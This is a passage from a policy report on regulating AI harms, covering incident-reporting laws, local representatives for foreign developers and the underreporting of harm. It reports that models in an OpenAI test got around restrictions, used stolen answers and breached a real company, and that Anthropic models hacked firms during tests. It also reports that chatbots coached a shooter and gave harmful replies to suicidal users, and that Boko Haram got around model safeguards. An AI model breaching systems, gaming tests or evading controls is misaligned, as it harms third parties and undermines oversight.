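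The first is that the model used deceptive techniques against the developer to get around its controls. The models bypassed restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers, but they may just have been using every means available to finish the task. The public does not know whether they tried to hide what they were doing.

The event must also have happened outside an evaluation designed to produce this behaviour. Arnold and Llerena think this condition is arguably met. OpenAI was testing for hacking ability in a closed environment and, as far as anyone knows, had not planned for an attack on a real company.

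The hardest condition to meet is that the event shows a "materially increased catastrophic risk". The breach caused limited financial damage and fell far short of the mass deaths or billion-dollar losses that the law is meant to address.

Arnold and Llerena conclude that coverage is unclear, whereas Pho, cited above, reported that California's law did not apply. The difference is small in practice, because the developer knows the facts, makes the first judgement about whether the conditions are met, and can easily read an unclear duty as no duty. It also has to decide whether its model was deceptive before anyone outside can examine the evidence. Arnold and Llerena object that reporting is supposed to produce this information, so a law should not demand it in advance. They would require developers to report loss of control or the theft of a model even if no harm resulted. To limit the burden,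 they would accept a simple notice at first and a fuller report once the company has dealt with the emergency.

The state might not have learned much even from a mandatory report. Existing state laws require little more than the date and a short summary of the incident. Arnold and Llerena want to know how OpenAI had secured the test environment, how long it took to notice the breach and whether anything similar had happened before. Agencies would need investigative powers to find out.

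The answer may be different in the EU, since Bastians and Herbosch concluded that the breach was reportable there. The report would have gone to the AI Office in confidence.

Merken and Scarcella add that Anthropic has reported that some of its models hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. If a model hacked into a hospital in Nairobi, none of the American or European laws above would require the developer to inform Kenya. The hospital might have to report the intrusion under Kenyan data protection law if patients' records leaked, but it would be reporting an unknown attacker. Hugging Face was able to say that its attacker was an AI agent, but a hospital with a smaller security team might not work that out.

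### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to Canadian police. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned the suspect's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without referring her to the police.

OpenAI's vice president of global policy gave the company's version of events in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected the account, and staff then reviewed it to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to refer the case to law enforcement. They banned the account but did not refer it, because they saw no "credible and imminent planning" of violence, which was the company's threshold for referral. After the police released the suspect's name, OpenAI found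 that she had opened a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed. It reported that account to the police.

The Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI said it considered alerting Canadian authorities in 2025. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) also confirmed in the story that OpenAI contacted them after the shooting.

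OpenAI does not appear to have had any legal duty to report earlier. Schwab and colleagues found no duty to report serious AI incidents in eight jurisdictions, including Canada. Canadian law does require internet services to report child sexual abuse material, but for signs of planned violence, OpenAI applied its own threshold.

A law like the EU's would not have helped in June 2025, because nobody had yet been hurt. Article 55 might have applied after the shooting, if the conversations had contributed to the deaths, but by then the police were already investigating. Vietnam's definition includes events that risk significant harm, so it might have covered the account in time. Most duties to report AI incidents apply only after someone has been hurt, but this case called for a duty to warn, which applies as soon as there is a threat.

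O'Leary writes in her letter that experts in mental health and behaviour now help OpenAI assess difficult cases, and that a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company will consider a referral. She writes that OpenAI would refer the banned account to the police under the new criteria. The company also promised a direct point of contact with Canadian police and better detection of people who return after a ban. These changes are improvements, but they fall short of a duty under the four-element test. They include an addressee and a trigger, which OpenAI can rewrite, but no deadline or penalty.

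Solomon also wanted OpenAI to reconsider whether to refer any of the messages it had flagged in the past year to the RCMP, according to Osman's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (2026). By late September, after media reports that ChatGPT had coached the shooter, Prime Minister Mark Carney had promised that Parliament would address AI safety that autumn, according to Karadeglija's *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026). The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat* (2026) reports that British Columbia's attorney general asked for a change to the Criminal Code to make AI accountable.

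The main proposal before Parliament is Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which also covers chatbots. *Canada's Bill C-34* (Sookman, 2026) explains that if a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot would have to immediately break off the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. The bill would also create a Digital Safety Commission and penalties of up to $10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater.

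The bill does not, however, require a chatbot company to call the police. The text published by the Parliament of Canada obliges the operator to give the Commission a digital safety plan that describes the criteria, "if any", it uses to decide whether to notify police of a threat to someone's life. The plan must also state how many notifications the operator made, to which agencies and in what circumstances. A company with no criteria could apparently comply by saying so. The government could add a duty later, because the bill allows regulations on how operators must handle users who express such intentions.

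There are good reasons to hesitate before making such reports compulsory. O'Leary notes that hundreds of millions of people use OpenAI's products. If the company wrongly referred one user in 100,000 out of 300 million, police forces around the world would receive 3,000 mistaken reports about people's private conversations. A rule that developers must always inform the police in the user's country would also apply in countries where the police jail dissidents. Canada can reasonably ask for a duty to warn its own police, but a universal rule would be dangerous without a high threshold for reporting and some way for a developer to refuse.

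Canada also had advantages that most importing countries lack. By the end of February, four federal ministers had met with OpenAI, and the company agreed at their request to set up a direct line to Canadian police. Even so, Canadian officials have had trouble getting information. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents related to the shooting, and in October the company asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order, as The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports.

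In early December Bill C-34 was still in committee. MediaPolicy.ca, in *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), expects amendments in the new year and identifies the ban on social media accounts for under-16s and the definition of online hate as the main disputes. Geist (2026), in *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, concentrated on the same two subjects before the committee, and on how much the bill leaves to regulation. The regulations may have to settle whether a chatbot company must warn the police.

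## Legal presence and the local representative

Canada's ministers could get OpenAI to a meeting because the company wanted to keep doing business there. A developer that doesn't care about a country can ignore its letters, and the government's options then depend on what the developer has in that country. Officials call this legal presence, but the term covers four separate things:

- reach, which means that the country's law claims to apply to the company even though it acts from abroad;
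- an office in the country, with staff;
- assets in the country that a court can seize;
- a local representative, which is a person or firm in the country that the company has appointed to answer to the authorities.

A company can have any of these without the others.

### What each kind of presence allows

A regulator has no legal ground to demand anything from a foreign company unless it has legal reach over that company. A legislature can create that reach by passing a law. Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, applies to AI systems abroad if they affect users or markets in Korea, as the law firm Cooley explains. But companies can dispute such claims. In 2022 Britain's privacy regulator fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, and a tribunal overturned the fine because Clearview's customers were foreign police forces and similar bodies. A higher tribunal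 restored the regulator's authority in October 2025, more than three years after the fine. Legal reach also only entitles officials to give a foreign developer an order, and doesn't give them a way to make the developer comply.

If the company has a local office, inspectors can visit, copy files and question staff. In 2012 British inspectors visiting the drug company Roche learned that it had not properly assessed about 80,000 reports from a support programme for American patients, including some 15,000 reports of deaths. Without an office, officials have to ask the company for its records or seek help from its home government. A sales office may not be much better, since its staff probably can't open the logs. A Korean ministry official quoted by 이 (2026), in *국내 대리인 신고 '앤트로픽'뿐…정부, 해외 AI 기업과 연내 회동*, said that a developer with a Korean subsidiary may still need a representative if its foreign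 headquarters runs the service.

If a company refuses to pay a fine, the authorities can collect it from the company's local assets, including money that local customers owe it. For example, if a local bank pays a developer $10,000 a month for its model, a court may be able to order the bank to pay that money to the state instead. If the company has no local assets, the authorities have to go to a court in a country where it does have money. That court may enforce an award of damages to an injured patient, but American courts generally refuse to collect fines for foreign governments.

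Officials can deliver a letter to a local representative, so the company can't claim it never arrived. Without a representative, officials may have to use diplomatic or treaty channels, which can take months, or write to a customer support address. A Korean official told The Asia Business Daily that it is difficult to handle complaints or provide remedies when a foreign company has no local address. The EU gives a similar reason for its own rule. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 82*, which reproduces part of the AI Act's preamble, someone in the EU must be able to give authorities the necessary information "under all circumstances". But a representative with no money and no access to the developer's records can do little more than forward letters to the developer.

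### Representatives in medicine

Medicines regulators have an advantage here because they can make local presence a condition of sale. If a foreign company has nobody in the country, the regulator can refuse to license its drug, and customs officers can stop shipments at the border.

To hold a licence for a medicine in the EU, a company must be established there. It must also have a qualified person for pharmacovigilance, who lives and works in the EU or an associated country and oversees the company's whole system for monitoring safety. The company must report serious suspected reactions that occur anywhere in the world within 15 days, and non-serious ones that occur in the EU within 90 days. The qualified person makes sure this happens and answers regulators' questions. The main penalties fall on the company. If the medicine has an EU-wide licence, the European Commission can fine the company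 up to 5% of its EU turnover, and regulators can suspend the licence.

The EU's rules for medical devices are stricter. A manufacturer outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative, who keeps the technical documents, cooperates with regulators and immediately tells the manufacturer about complaints and suspected incidents. The manufacturer then reports serious incidents to the authorities. If the manufacturer has broken its obligations and a defective device injures someone, the representative is liable together with the manufacturer. For example, if a court awards a patient €2 million for a faulty heart pump and the manufacturer in Shenzhen ignores the judgment, the patient can collect the whole sum from the representative in Dublin. Representatives therefore have good reason to buy insurance and to examine a manufacturer's documents before agreeing to represent it.

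Australia puts the duty directly on a local firm, called the sponsor. The sponsor imports, makes or supplies the product and holds its entry in the national register. It must be resident or do business in Australia. For medicines, it must report serious reactions in Australia within 15 days and significant safety issues within 72 hours. For devices, it has 48 hours to report a serious threat to public health, 10 days for a death or serious injury, and 30 days for a near miss that could kill or seriously injure someone if it happened again. A sponsor that fails to report can face prosecution or civil penalties running to millions of dollars, and the regulator can cancel the product's registration.

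Kenya, Tanzania, Uganda and Rwanda are among the African countries whose regulators require a foreign manufacturer to appoint a local technical representative. The representative is often an importer or a local pharmaceutical firm acting under a power of attorney. It usually monitors the product on the market, reports serious reactions and defects, relays messages and organises recalls. Deadlines and fines vary by country, but the regulator can generally suspend or cancel the product's registration. This model is the most relevant for a small importing country because it doesn't require the manufacturer to open an office or inspectors to visit a factory abroad.

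### Representatives for AI

Article 54 of the EU AI Act, one of the Act's two rules on representatives, has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025 (text at artificialintelligenceact.eu). It requires a developer outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU before putting its model on the market there. The representative keeps the technical documentation for ten years, gives the AI Office the information it needs to check compliance, and cooperates with any action the authorities take.

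The representative has no separate duty to report incidents to the authorities, but it must verify that the developer has met its own obligations, which include reporting serious incidents if the model has systemic risk. If the representative has reason to think the developer is breaking the Act, it must resign and immediately tell the AI Office why. This could give the authorities a useful warning, but it would leave them without a representative when they needed one.

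Article 22 creates a similar role for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 22*, the representative must give an authority access to a system's automatically generated logs if the authority makes a reasoned request and the provider controls the logs. Article 54 doesn't mention logs, so an official investigating a death linked to a general chatbot could get the model's technical documentation from the representative without getting the conversation. Article 22 starts to apply in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 22*.

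Friedl (2025), writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing, explains that authorities must restrict or prohibit a system or model if its provider persistently fails to appoint a representative. Fines have the same ceiling as those for breaching Article 55. Friedl says representatives can also be fined. But the clause he cites refers to representatives under Article 22, and the separate provision on fines for general-purpose models, quoted by the European Commission, mentions only providers.

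Neither article makes the representative pay an injured person, though the rule for medical devices can. The EU's new product liability directive may change this. It covers software put on the market after 9 December 2026 and allows claims against a foreign manufacturer's authorised representative. Courts will have to decide whether a representative appointed under the AI Act counts as one under the directive.

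In Korea, Article 36 of the AI Basic Act requires a representative if a foreign AI company has no address or business office in the country and meets any one of four conditions:

- its total revenue in the previous year was at least 1 trillion won, about $750 million;
- its revenue from AI services was at least 10 billion won, about $7.5 million;
- it had an average of at least one million Korean users a day in the last three months of the year;
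- it has been fined for disobeying an order from the science ministry to stop or correct a violation.

In *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?*, the Korean lawyer 이 (2026) describes the representative's three tasks. The representative submits the results of safety measures for the most advanced systems, asks the ministry to confirm whether a system is "high-impact", and supports safety measures for high-impact systems, including by checking that the documents are accurate and up to date. These tasks do not include reporting that a chatbot has hurt someone. The company must publish the representative's contact details, and if the representative breaks the law in carrying out these tasks, the violation counts as the company's.

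The maximum fine for not appointing a representative is 30 million won (about $21,000 by Cooley's estimate), but the enforcement decree sets the fine at a flat 20 million won. That is 0.002% of the revenue of a company that only just meets the 1 trillion won threshold. Under the EU's 3% ceiling, the same company could be fined at least 1,500 times as much. Korea is also suspending fines for at least a year, though *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, notes an exception for serious social harm such as loss of life.

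By August 2026 only Anthropic had completed the appointment and registration. Google was correcting its application, and OpenAI had not finished. OpenAI had appointed a Korean representative in April 2026, but under the country's privacy law, the DigitalToday reporter Son explains. That law requires foreign companies with a Korean subsidiary to appoint the subsidiary. OpenAI updated its privacy policy one day before the deadline. According to Prighter's *Designation of Domestic Agents*, a representative under the privacy law does the work of a privacy officer, notifies people and authorities of data leaks, and submits documents to the regulator. The representative would therefore have to act if ChatGPT leaked a Korean patient's records, but probably would not have to if ChatGPT recommended a fatal dose.

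Companies may be delaying mainly for reasons other than the low fine. A ministry official told Son that they were still working out how much authority a representative should have, and that they worried more about the effects on their contracts and obligations under international law than about the penalty. Industry sources told 이 of ZDNet Korea that companies had also delayed because they already talked to the ministry through other channels and because some expected the rules to change.

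Vietnam's AI law sets requirements according to risk. A foreign provider of a high-risk system must have a lawful contact point in Vietnam. If the system needs certification before use, the provider must have a commercial presence or an authorised representative there. A contact point provides an address for correspondence, but it is less than the local sponsor that Australia requires for a medicine.

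| Role | Does it report harm to the authorities itself? | Who can be penalised? |
|---|---|---|
| EU qualified person, medicines | Oversees the company's reports | Mainly the company |
| EU authorised representative, devices | No, it alerts the manufacturer | Both, and both may owe damages |
| Australian sponsor | Yes | The sponsor |
| Local technical representative, several African countries | Usually | Varies, and the product can lose its registration |
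| EU AI Act, Article 54 | No, it checks that the developer does | The developer |
| EU AI Act, Article 22 | No | Both |
| Korea, Article 36 | No | The developer |

### Should an importing country require one?

The case for requiring a representative rests on five claims:

1. Models from foreign developers harm people in the country.
2. To deal with the harm, the authorities need something that only the developer or host can provide, such as a log or a corrected model.
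3. A developer with no presence in the country can refuse at little cost.
4. A representative makes refusal harder or more expensive.
5. Most developers would rather appoint a representative than leave the market.

There is little doubt that people are harmed or that much of the evidence is abroad. It is less clear whether a local representative makes a difference and whether developers will stay.

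A developer may well leave a small market rather than pay for a local representative. Suppose a representative costs $50,000 a year and a subscription costs $240 a year. In a country with 50,000 subscribers, the developer earns $12 million and can easily cover the expense. With 150 subscribers it earns $36,000, so it would save money by closing their accounts, and users of the free version would lose the service too. Small countries could avoid this by sharing a representative. In the EU, one appointment under Article 54 already covers all 27 member states, and a regional bloc such as the East African Community could try something similar.

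A representative may also be just an address, with no knowledge of the company and no power over it. Korea has had this problem for years. *Youngsik Kim Proposes 'Google Proxy Law'* (Kang, 2021) reports on a bill to stop companies such as Google and Apple from using paper companies as their agents. Before Korea's stricter privacy rule took effect in October 2025, the regulator found that sixteen foreign companies with Korean subsidiaries, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had instead appointed law firms or separate companies as their representatives. A bill from May 2026 would extend the preference for subsidiaries to the AI law and require a named contact who is always reachable.

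A subsidiary may not be enough if its staff have to ask headquarters for everything. Anthropic appointed its Korean subsidiary as its representative and named a legal executive at headquarters as the person responsible. The executive probably has more influence over the developer than a local law firm would, but Korean authorities would find it harder to compel someone abroad to appear. A regulator could test a representative by requesting the log of a particular conversation and timing the response. Making the representative liable, as the EU does for medical devices, would also discourage firms from selling representation that provides little more than a local address.

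Thresholds can exempt small developers whose products are dangerous. A companion chatbot with 900,000 daily users in Korea and 9 billion won in revenue would need no representative under Article 36, even if it regularly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy*, from the American technology think tank ITIF, argues that a high-impact system should trigger oversight, whatever the developer's size or nationality. ITIF also objects that the rule singles out foreign companies, but this is less convincing because a Korean company already has an address where officials can find it. The user threshold is also hard to enforce because the developer has the figures and the ministry may not.

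Korea has tried adding harm as a trigger. *Apple, Google, OpenAI face tighter FTC scrutiny over Korean representative rule* (Lee, 2026) describes a separate e-commerce law that requires some foreign platforms to appoint representatives by 21 January 2027. The regulator met OpenAI, Alibaba and Temu in October to explain the rule. Size alone can trigger the duty, but a company of any size can also be covered if it has caused, or is likely to cause, significant consumer harm. However, harm counts only if the company has broken the e-commerce law and the regulator has ordered it to submit information. The AI law's fourth condition applies only after the ministry has fined the company for disobeying an order. In both cases, officials have to deal with a company abroad before they can require it to appoint a local representative. A rule triggered by a credible report of a death or serious injury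 would avoid this.

Open-weight models present a different problem because there may be no seller. Article 54 exempts developers of free and open-source models unless the model has systemic risk. The exemption is reasonable for a university group that publishes a small model and earns nothing from it. But even a large developer's representative cannot control downloaded copies, so the country has to place the duty on whoever hosts or deploys them locally.

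### DeepSeek in Italy

On 28 January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked the two companies behind the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek what personal data they collected, why, and whether they stored it in China. It gave them 20 days to answer. They replied almost at once that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the authority called the reply completely insufficient and ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data.

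The Italian authority had the better legal argument. The GDPR covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU, and Italians had been downloading DeepSeek's app from their local app stores. The GDPR already required most such companies to appoint a representative in the EU. But DeepSeek had no office in Italy to inspect and no obvious assets there to seize. Authorities in Korea and Germany also acted against the app, and they too had to rely partly on Apple and Google, which have a presence in their countries.

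DeepSeek later became more cooperative. In January 2026 Italy's competition authority closed a separate case after the company promised to warn users more clearly that the chatbot's answers could be false. That was close to the correction an importing country would want after a harmful answer, and Italy obtained it even though DeepSeek had no office there. This is some evidence that a developer may negotiate to keep access to a large market, though a much smaller country might not get the same response.

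### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

Clearview AI collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet and built a search engine for police. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had failed to comply, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. By late 2025 there was no public sign that Clearview had paid any of the total of nearly €96 million.

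Clearview responded to the Dutch fine by saying that it had no place of business or customers in the EU and that the decision was unenforceable. In practice it was largely right, because it had little or nothing in Europe to seize and its customers were mostly American, so it lost nothing by being unwelcome there. Italy had also ordered Clearview to appoint a representative in the EU, but it could enforce that order no more easily than it could collect a fine.

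Clearview is the hardest case for supporters of a representative rule. The rule works on companies that want something from the country, and Clearview wanted only photographs, which it could collect from abroad. An AI developer could be in a similar position if its model harms people who never use it, for example when a criminal abroad uses the model to clone the voices of people in Peru. The Dutch authority said it would investigate whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally responsible, which might at least affect where they travel.

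### X in Brazil

X, Elon Musk's social network, had millions of users in Brazil, as well as an office, a bank account and a legal representative there. In August 2024 it was refusing orders from a Supreme Court judge, Alexandre de Moraes, to block certain accounts. Moraes threatened to arrest the representative, and on 17 August X announced it was closing the office. Moraes later gave the company 24 hours to name a new representative and, when it didn't, suspended X nationwide on 30 August.

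Brazil could still seize some money. The court froze bank accounts belonging to X and to Starlink, another company Musk controlled, and in September it transferred about 18 million reais ($3.3 million) to the state. X then appointed a representative, blocked the user accounts at issue and paid the remaining fines, which brought the total to 28.6 million reais. Moraes lifted the suspension on 8 October.

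Brazil could still put pressure on X after the company closed its office there, because X had local assets and wanted its large Brazilian audience back. The suspension probably mattered more than the fines, which were small for a company of that size. But it also cut off more than 20 million people from the service for over five weeks, and a country with a few thousand users would have had much less leverage.

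The threat of arrest is a reason to limit what a representative is liable for. Few people will accept the job if they can go to prison for a decision the developer made in California, and a government could use the same threat to make the developer hand over a journalist's conversations. An importing country that wants information about injuries can make the representative liable for damages and for withholding safety records, but not for disobeying orders about what users may say.

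## Why most harms are never reported

A regulator can question a developer, or its local representative, only about harms the regulator has heard of. Drug regulators hear of a small minority of the harms medicines cause, even though they have collected reports for decades and most patients know which pills they took. People harmed by AI often have nowhere to report the harm, and many don't know that a model was involved.

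### How much medicine misses

Researchers measure underreporting of drug reactions by searching intensively for reactions in one place, such as a hospital, and then checking how many of them reached the reporting system. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006). The median rate of underreporting was 94%, and the middle half of the results lay between 82% and 98%.

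Doctors do not reliably report even serious drug reactions. In general practice, the median share that went unreported was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. In hospitals, it was 95% for serious reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, an often fatal reaction in which the skin comes away in sheets. Over six years, only 4% of 674 episodes were reported to the national monitoring programme. Reporting was much higher at a single Australian centre, where reports were filed for 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions.

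If people report 6% of harms, ten harms have a 46% chance of producing at least one report (1 − 0.94^10). That chance would rise to 86% if people reported 18% of harms and fall to 18% if they reported 2%. At the 6% rate, the authority could expect three reports only after about 50 harms, and even then it would have a 42% chance of receiving fewer than three.

This arithmetic assumes that every harm has the same chance of leading to a report, but some clinics report often and many never do. In a Ugandan trial described below, 205 of 367 health facilities sent no reports during a follow-up that typically lasted about three years. If all ten patients had gone to one of those facilities, the authority would have received no reports.

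### Why people stay silent

In 1976 the British drug safety doctor William Inman listed reasons why doctors don't report adverse drug reactions, which became known as the "seven deadly sins". Other researchers have since added to the list. In *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (2023), García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues looked for these reasons in 65 studies from 36 countries. The table gives the share of studies that found each reason and, within those studies, the average share of respondents who said it affected their reporting.

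| Reason | Studies that found it | Respondents in those studies |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance of what, how or where to report | 86.2% | 37.8% |
| Lethargy, including lack of time | 84.6% | 33.3% |
| Complacency, the belief that only safe drugs reach the market | 46.2% | 28.6% |
| Diffidence, the fear of looking foolish over a mere suspicion | 44.6% | 26.9% |
| Insecurity about whether the drug was the cause | 33.8% | 34.4% |
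| No form to hand | 33.8% | 37.4% |
| Fear of a lawsuit | 29.2% | 19.5% |
| Indifference, the belief that one case adds nothing | 27.7% | 23.5% |
| No feedback on earlier reports | 9.2% | 29.4% |

In the six studies that found it, lack of feedback affected almost as many respondents as lethargy did, even though it looks unimportant in the first column. That column may partly reflect which questions researchers thought to ask. Most of the studies were surveys in which people explained their own behaviour, and none described the people who didn't answer. Still, the main reasons had barely changed since the same group's 2009 review, and personal traits such as age and sex made little difference.

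People often do not know how to report a harm. In *Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Ethiopia* (Hailu and Mohammed, 2020), a review of 13 studies, about a third of health professionals did not know how to report a reaction. *Patients lack knowledge on how to report adverse drug reactions*, in The Pharmaceutical Journal, describes a review of 21 studies in which patients were unaware of the reporting system or confused about how it worked. Patients who did report often wanted to spare others the same experience.

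All of these reasons could apply to AI. A user may assume that a famous chatbot must have passed some safety test, or may feel foolish for having believed it. Unapproved use of AI can be another reason not to report harm. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) notes that people may conceal such use at work or in their studies. A nurse who broke hospital rules by using a chatbot to translate a prescription would have to admit it to report a mistranslation.

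### The missing countries

VigiBase, the WHO's pooled database, held 32.2 million reports in August 2022. *Pharmacovigilance processes in low- and middle-income countries* found that 303,196 of them, or 0.9%, came from the WHO's African Region, which has roughly one in seven people worldwide. By October 2023 the share was 1.1%. *The Burden of Adverse Drug Reactions in Africa* found almost the same share, 1.02%, for 54 medicines whose effects depend on patients' genes. Evidence from other continents may be a poor guide to how these medicines affect African patients.

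The gap reflects differences in reporting more than differences in how often medicines hurt people. Eritrea, with a few million inhabitants, supplied 7.9% of the African Region's reports in 2022, while Nigeria, with more than 200 million, supplied 11.5%. A country's reporting can also improve quickly. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Buabeng, Dsane-Aidoo and colleagues, 2023) shows that Ghana went from 13 reports per million people in 2012 to 126 in 2018. More dangerous medicines surely can't explain a nearly tenfold rise in six years.

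AI incident databases have a similar gap. Between February 2020 and July 2026, African countries accounted for on average about 1.3% of the incidents in the OECD's monitor and 4.2% of those in the AI Incident Database, according to *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety* (Iradukunda, 2026). Africans probably use AI less than people elsewhere, which would explain some of the gap. But Africa has about 18% of the world's population, so even if Africans used AI at half the average rate, they would make up about 9% of users.

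Most of the African incidents in these databases were deepfakes, scams and other harms involving information. Iradukunda's explanation is that these harms are the easiest to discover because they happen in public. She does not blame the databases, since the AI Incident Database already searches African news and fact-checking sites. Harms that never become public don't appear on those sites.

Other countries also lose information when African cases go unrecorded. Iradukunda describes a July 2026 report that the terrorist group Boko Haram had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek to plan attacks and design weapons, and had found ways around the models' safeguards. Anyone with an internet connection could try the same methods.

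### What news-fed databases leave out

The OECD's monitor collects clusters of news articles and uses language models to sort them into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers who send in articles and editors who check them. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) points out that only a very small fraction of incidents in the news reach the AI Incident Database, and nearly all of those come from English-language articles.

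Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe six filters that a harm must pass before it appears in such a database. One of their examples is a credit model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. It could fail at any of the six:

1. Detection. Each applicant sees one refusal and has no way to see the pattern.
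2. Attribution. Applicants blame their own finances or the bank, and may not know that a model made the decision.
3. Recording. The bank may not keep a record of why it refused each loan.
4. Disclosure. Bank staff who notice the pattern have little reason to tell anyone outside.
5. Capture. If a local newspaper does run the story, the database may miss it.
6. Scope. An editor may reject the story because it does not describe a distinct incident.

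If each of the six filters let through half of the harms that reached it, only one in 64, or about 1.6%, would get into the database. When a chatbot in the United States gives a user a shocking reply and the user posts a screenshot, that harm passes most of the filters within a day.

The last filter can exclude harms that build up slowly. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* drew on two databases that both define an incident as a single event, and one of them, the AIAAIC Repository, requires the event to be "sudden". A teenager's growing dependence on a companion chatbot over a year is not such an event. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children, using accounts from journalists, litigants, regulators and platforms but none from children, and warns that these sources probably undercount slow harms.

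News coverage also favours famous companies. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, says that the databases overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies, so a faulty model from a small developer that is popular in only one importing country could easily escape notice. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that as AI becomes routine, journalists may also find individual failures less newsworthy. The number of recorded incidents could then fall because reporters had lost interest, even if failures were no less common.

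### Two partial measurements

The 94% figure for medicine comes from comparing official reports with an intensive search for harm. The closest equivalent for AI is an estimate by Mengesha and colleagues of the number of US conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it.

One estimate of bad chatbot responses to suicidal users starts from OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It applies this rate to all American chatbot users, estimated at 34 million a week in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. It then uses OpenAI's test results to estimate that the default ChatGPT model responded badly in about 60% of such conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% after that. The result is about 2.4 million bad responses in 2024 and 4 million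 in 2025.

The AI Incident Database had 12 matching entries for 2025. Six described individual people, three described safety tests, and three summarised many cases, including one based on OpenAI's statement about its users.

Many of the four million bad responses may have done no damage, so we can't conclude that the database missed 99.9997% of harms. The estimate also depends on other companies' chatbots and users being similar to OpenAI's, and one person can have several such conversations. But even if only one bad response in 10,000 led to real harm, there would have been 400 cases, and the database has only six entries about individuals. These are also American cases, in English, on a subject that newspapers were following closely.

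The other measurement comes from medical devices that contain AI. In the United States, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions involving these devices to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, found 943 reports linked to a set of 823 devices between 2010 and 2023. Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose meter, accounted for 594 of them. Babic and colleagues warn that these two may simply have had more diligent manufacturers.

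None of the reports gave the location of the event, and 32% lacked a date. In 73%, it was unclear whether the person reporting was a health professional, compared with 43% of reports on medical devices in general. Both reports classified as deaths indicated that the device had not been involved.

Babic and colleagues also describe a fault that no single report could reveal. Suppose a device tells each of 100 patients that they have an 80% chance of a disease, and only 30 of them have it. The device greatly overstates the risk, but a healthy patient has no grounds for complaint, because they were also given a 20% chance of being healthy. A doctor who finds a tool useless may also ignore it instead of reporting it.

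Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, added safety notices from 18 European countries to the American reports. Of 903 AI devices, 826 had no report or notice in either source. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices, including 22 with no report or notice. A regulator that relied on these sources would have had no warning about roughly half of the recalled devices, although Ren and colleagues searched by product and company name and may have missed some reports.

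Most importing countries would struggle to repeat these studies. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Kale and colleagues, 2026) reviewed regulators' databases around the world and found that most do not label which devices use AI. India's records of harm from devices are closed to the public, and South Africa has no public database of such records.

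### What raises reporting

The best evidence from a poorer country is a trial in Uganda of Med Safety, a phone app for reporting drug reactions. Kiguba, Ndagije and colleagues (*Adverse drug reaction reporting with the Med Safety app in Uganda*, 2025) randomly divided health facilities that treat people with HIV into two groups and analysed 367 of them. Pharmacists trained staff in both groups to report reactions on paper and online, and both groups received posters and six months of reminders. Staff in one group also learned to use the app.

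The facilities with the app sent 10.6 reports per 100,000 patient-months, and those without it sent 5.9. At these rates, a clinic with 900 patients would send about 1.1 reports a year with the app and 0.6 without it. After statistical adjustment, the rate was 1.73 times as high with the app (95% confidence interval 1.26 to 2.37). The difference was still there after two years.

Most of the gain was in milder reactions, which staff with the app reported about twice as often. For serious reactions the ratio was 1.22, with an interval of 0.83 to 1.78, so the app may have helped somewhat or not at all. Kiguba and colleagues suggest that staff report serious reactions whatever method they have, though Hazell and Shakir's hospital figures give reason to doubt that. Many of the serious reports also lacked basic details, such as when the reaction began.

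Every facility received training, so the trial measures only the app's added effect. Halfway through, the researchers had three times as many reports as they had planned for, possibly because the training and reminders raised reporting in both groups.

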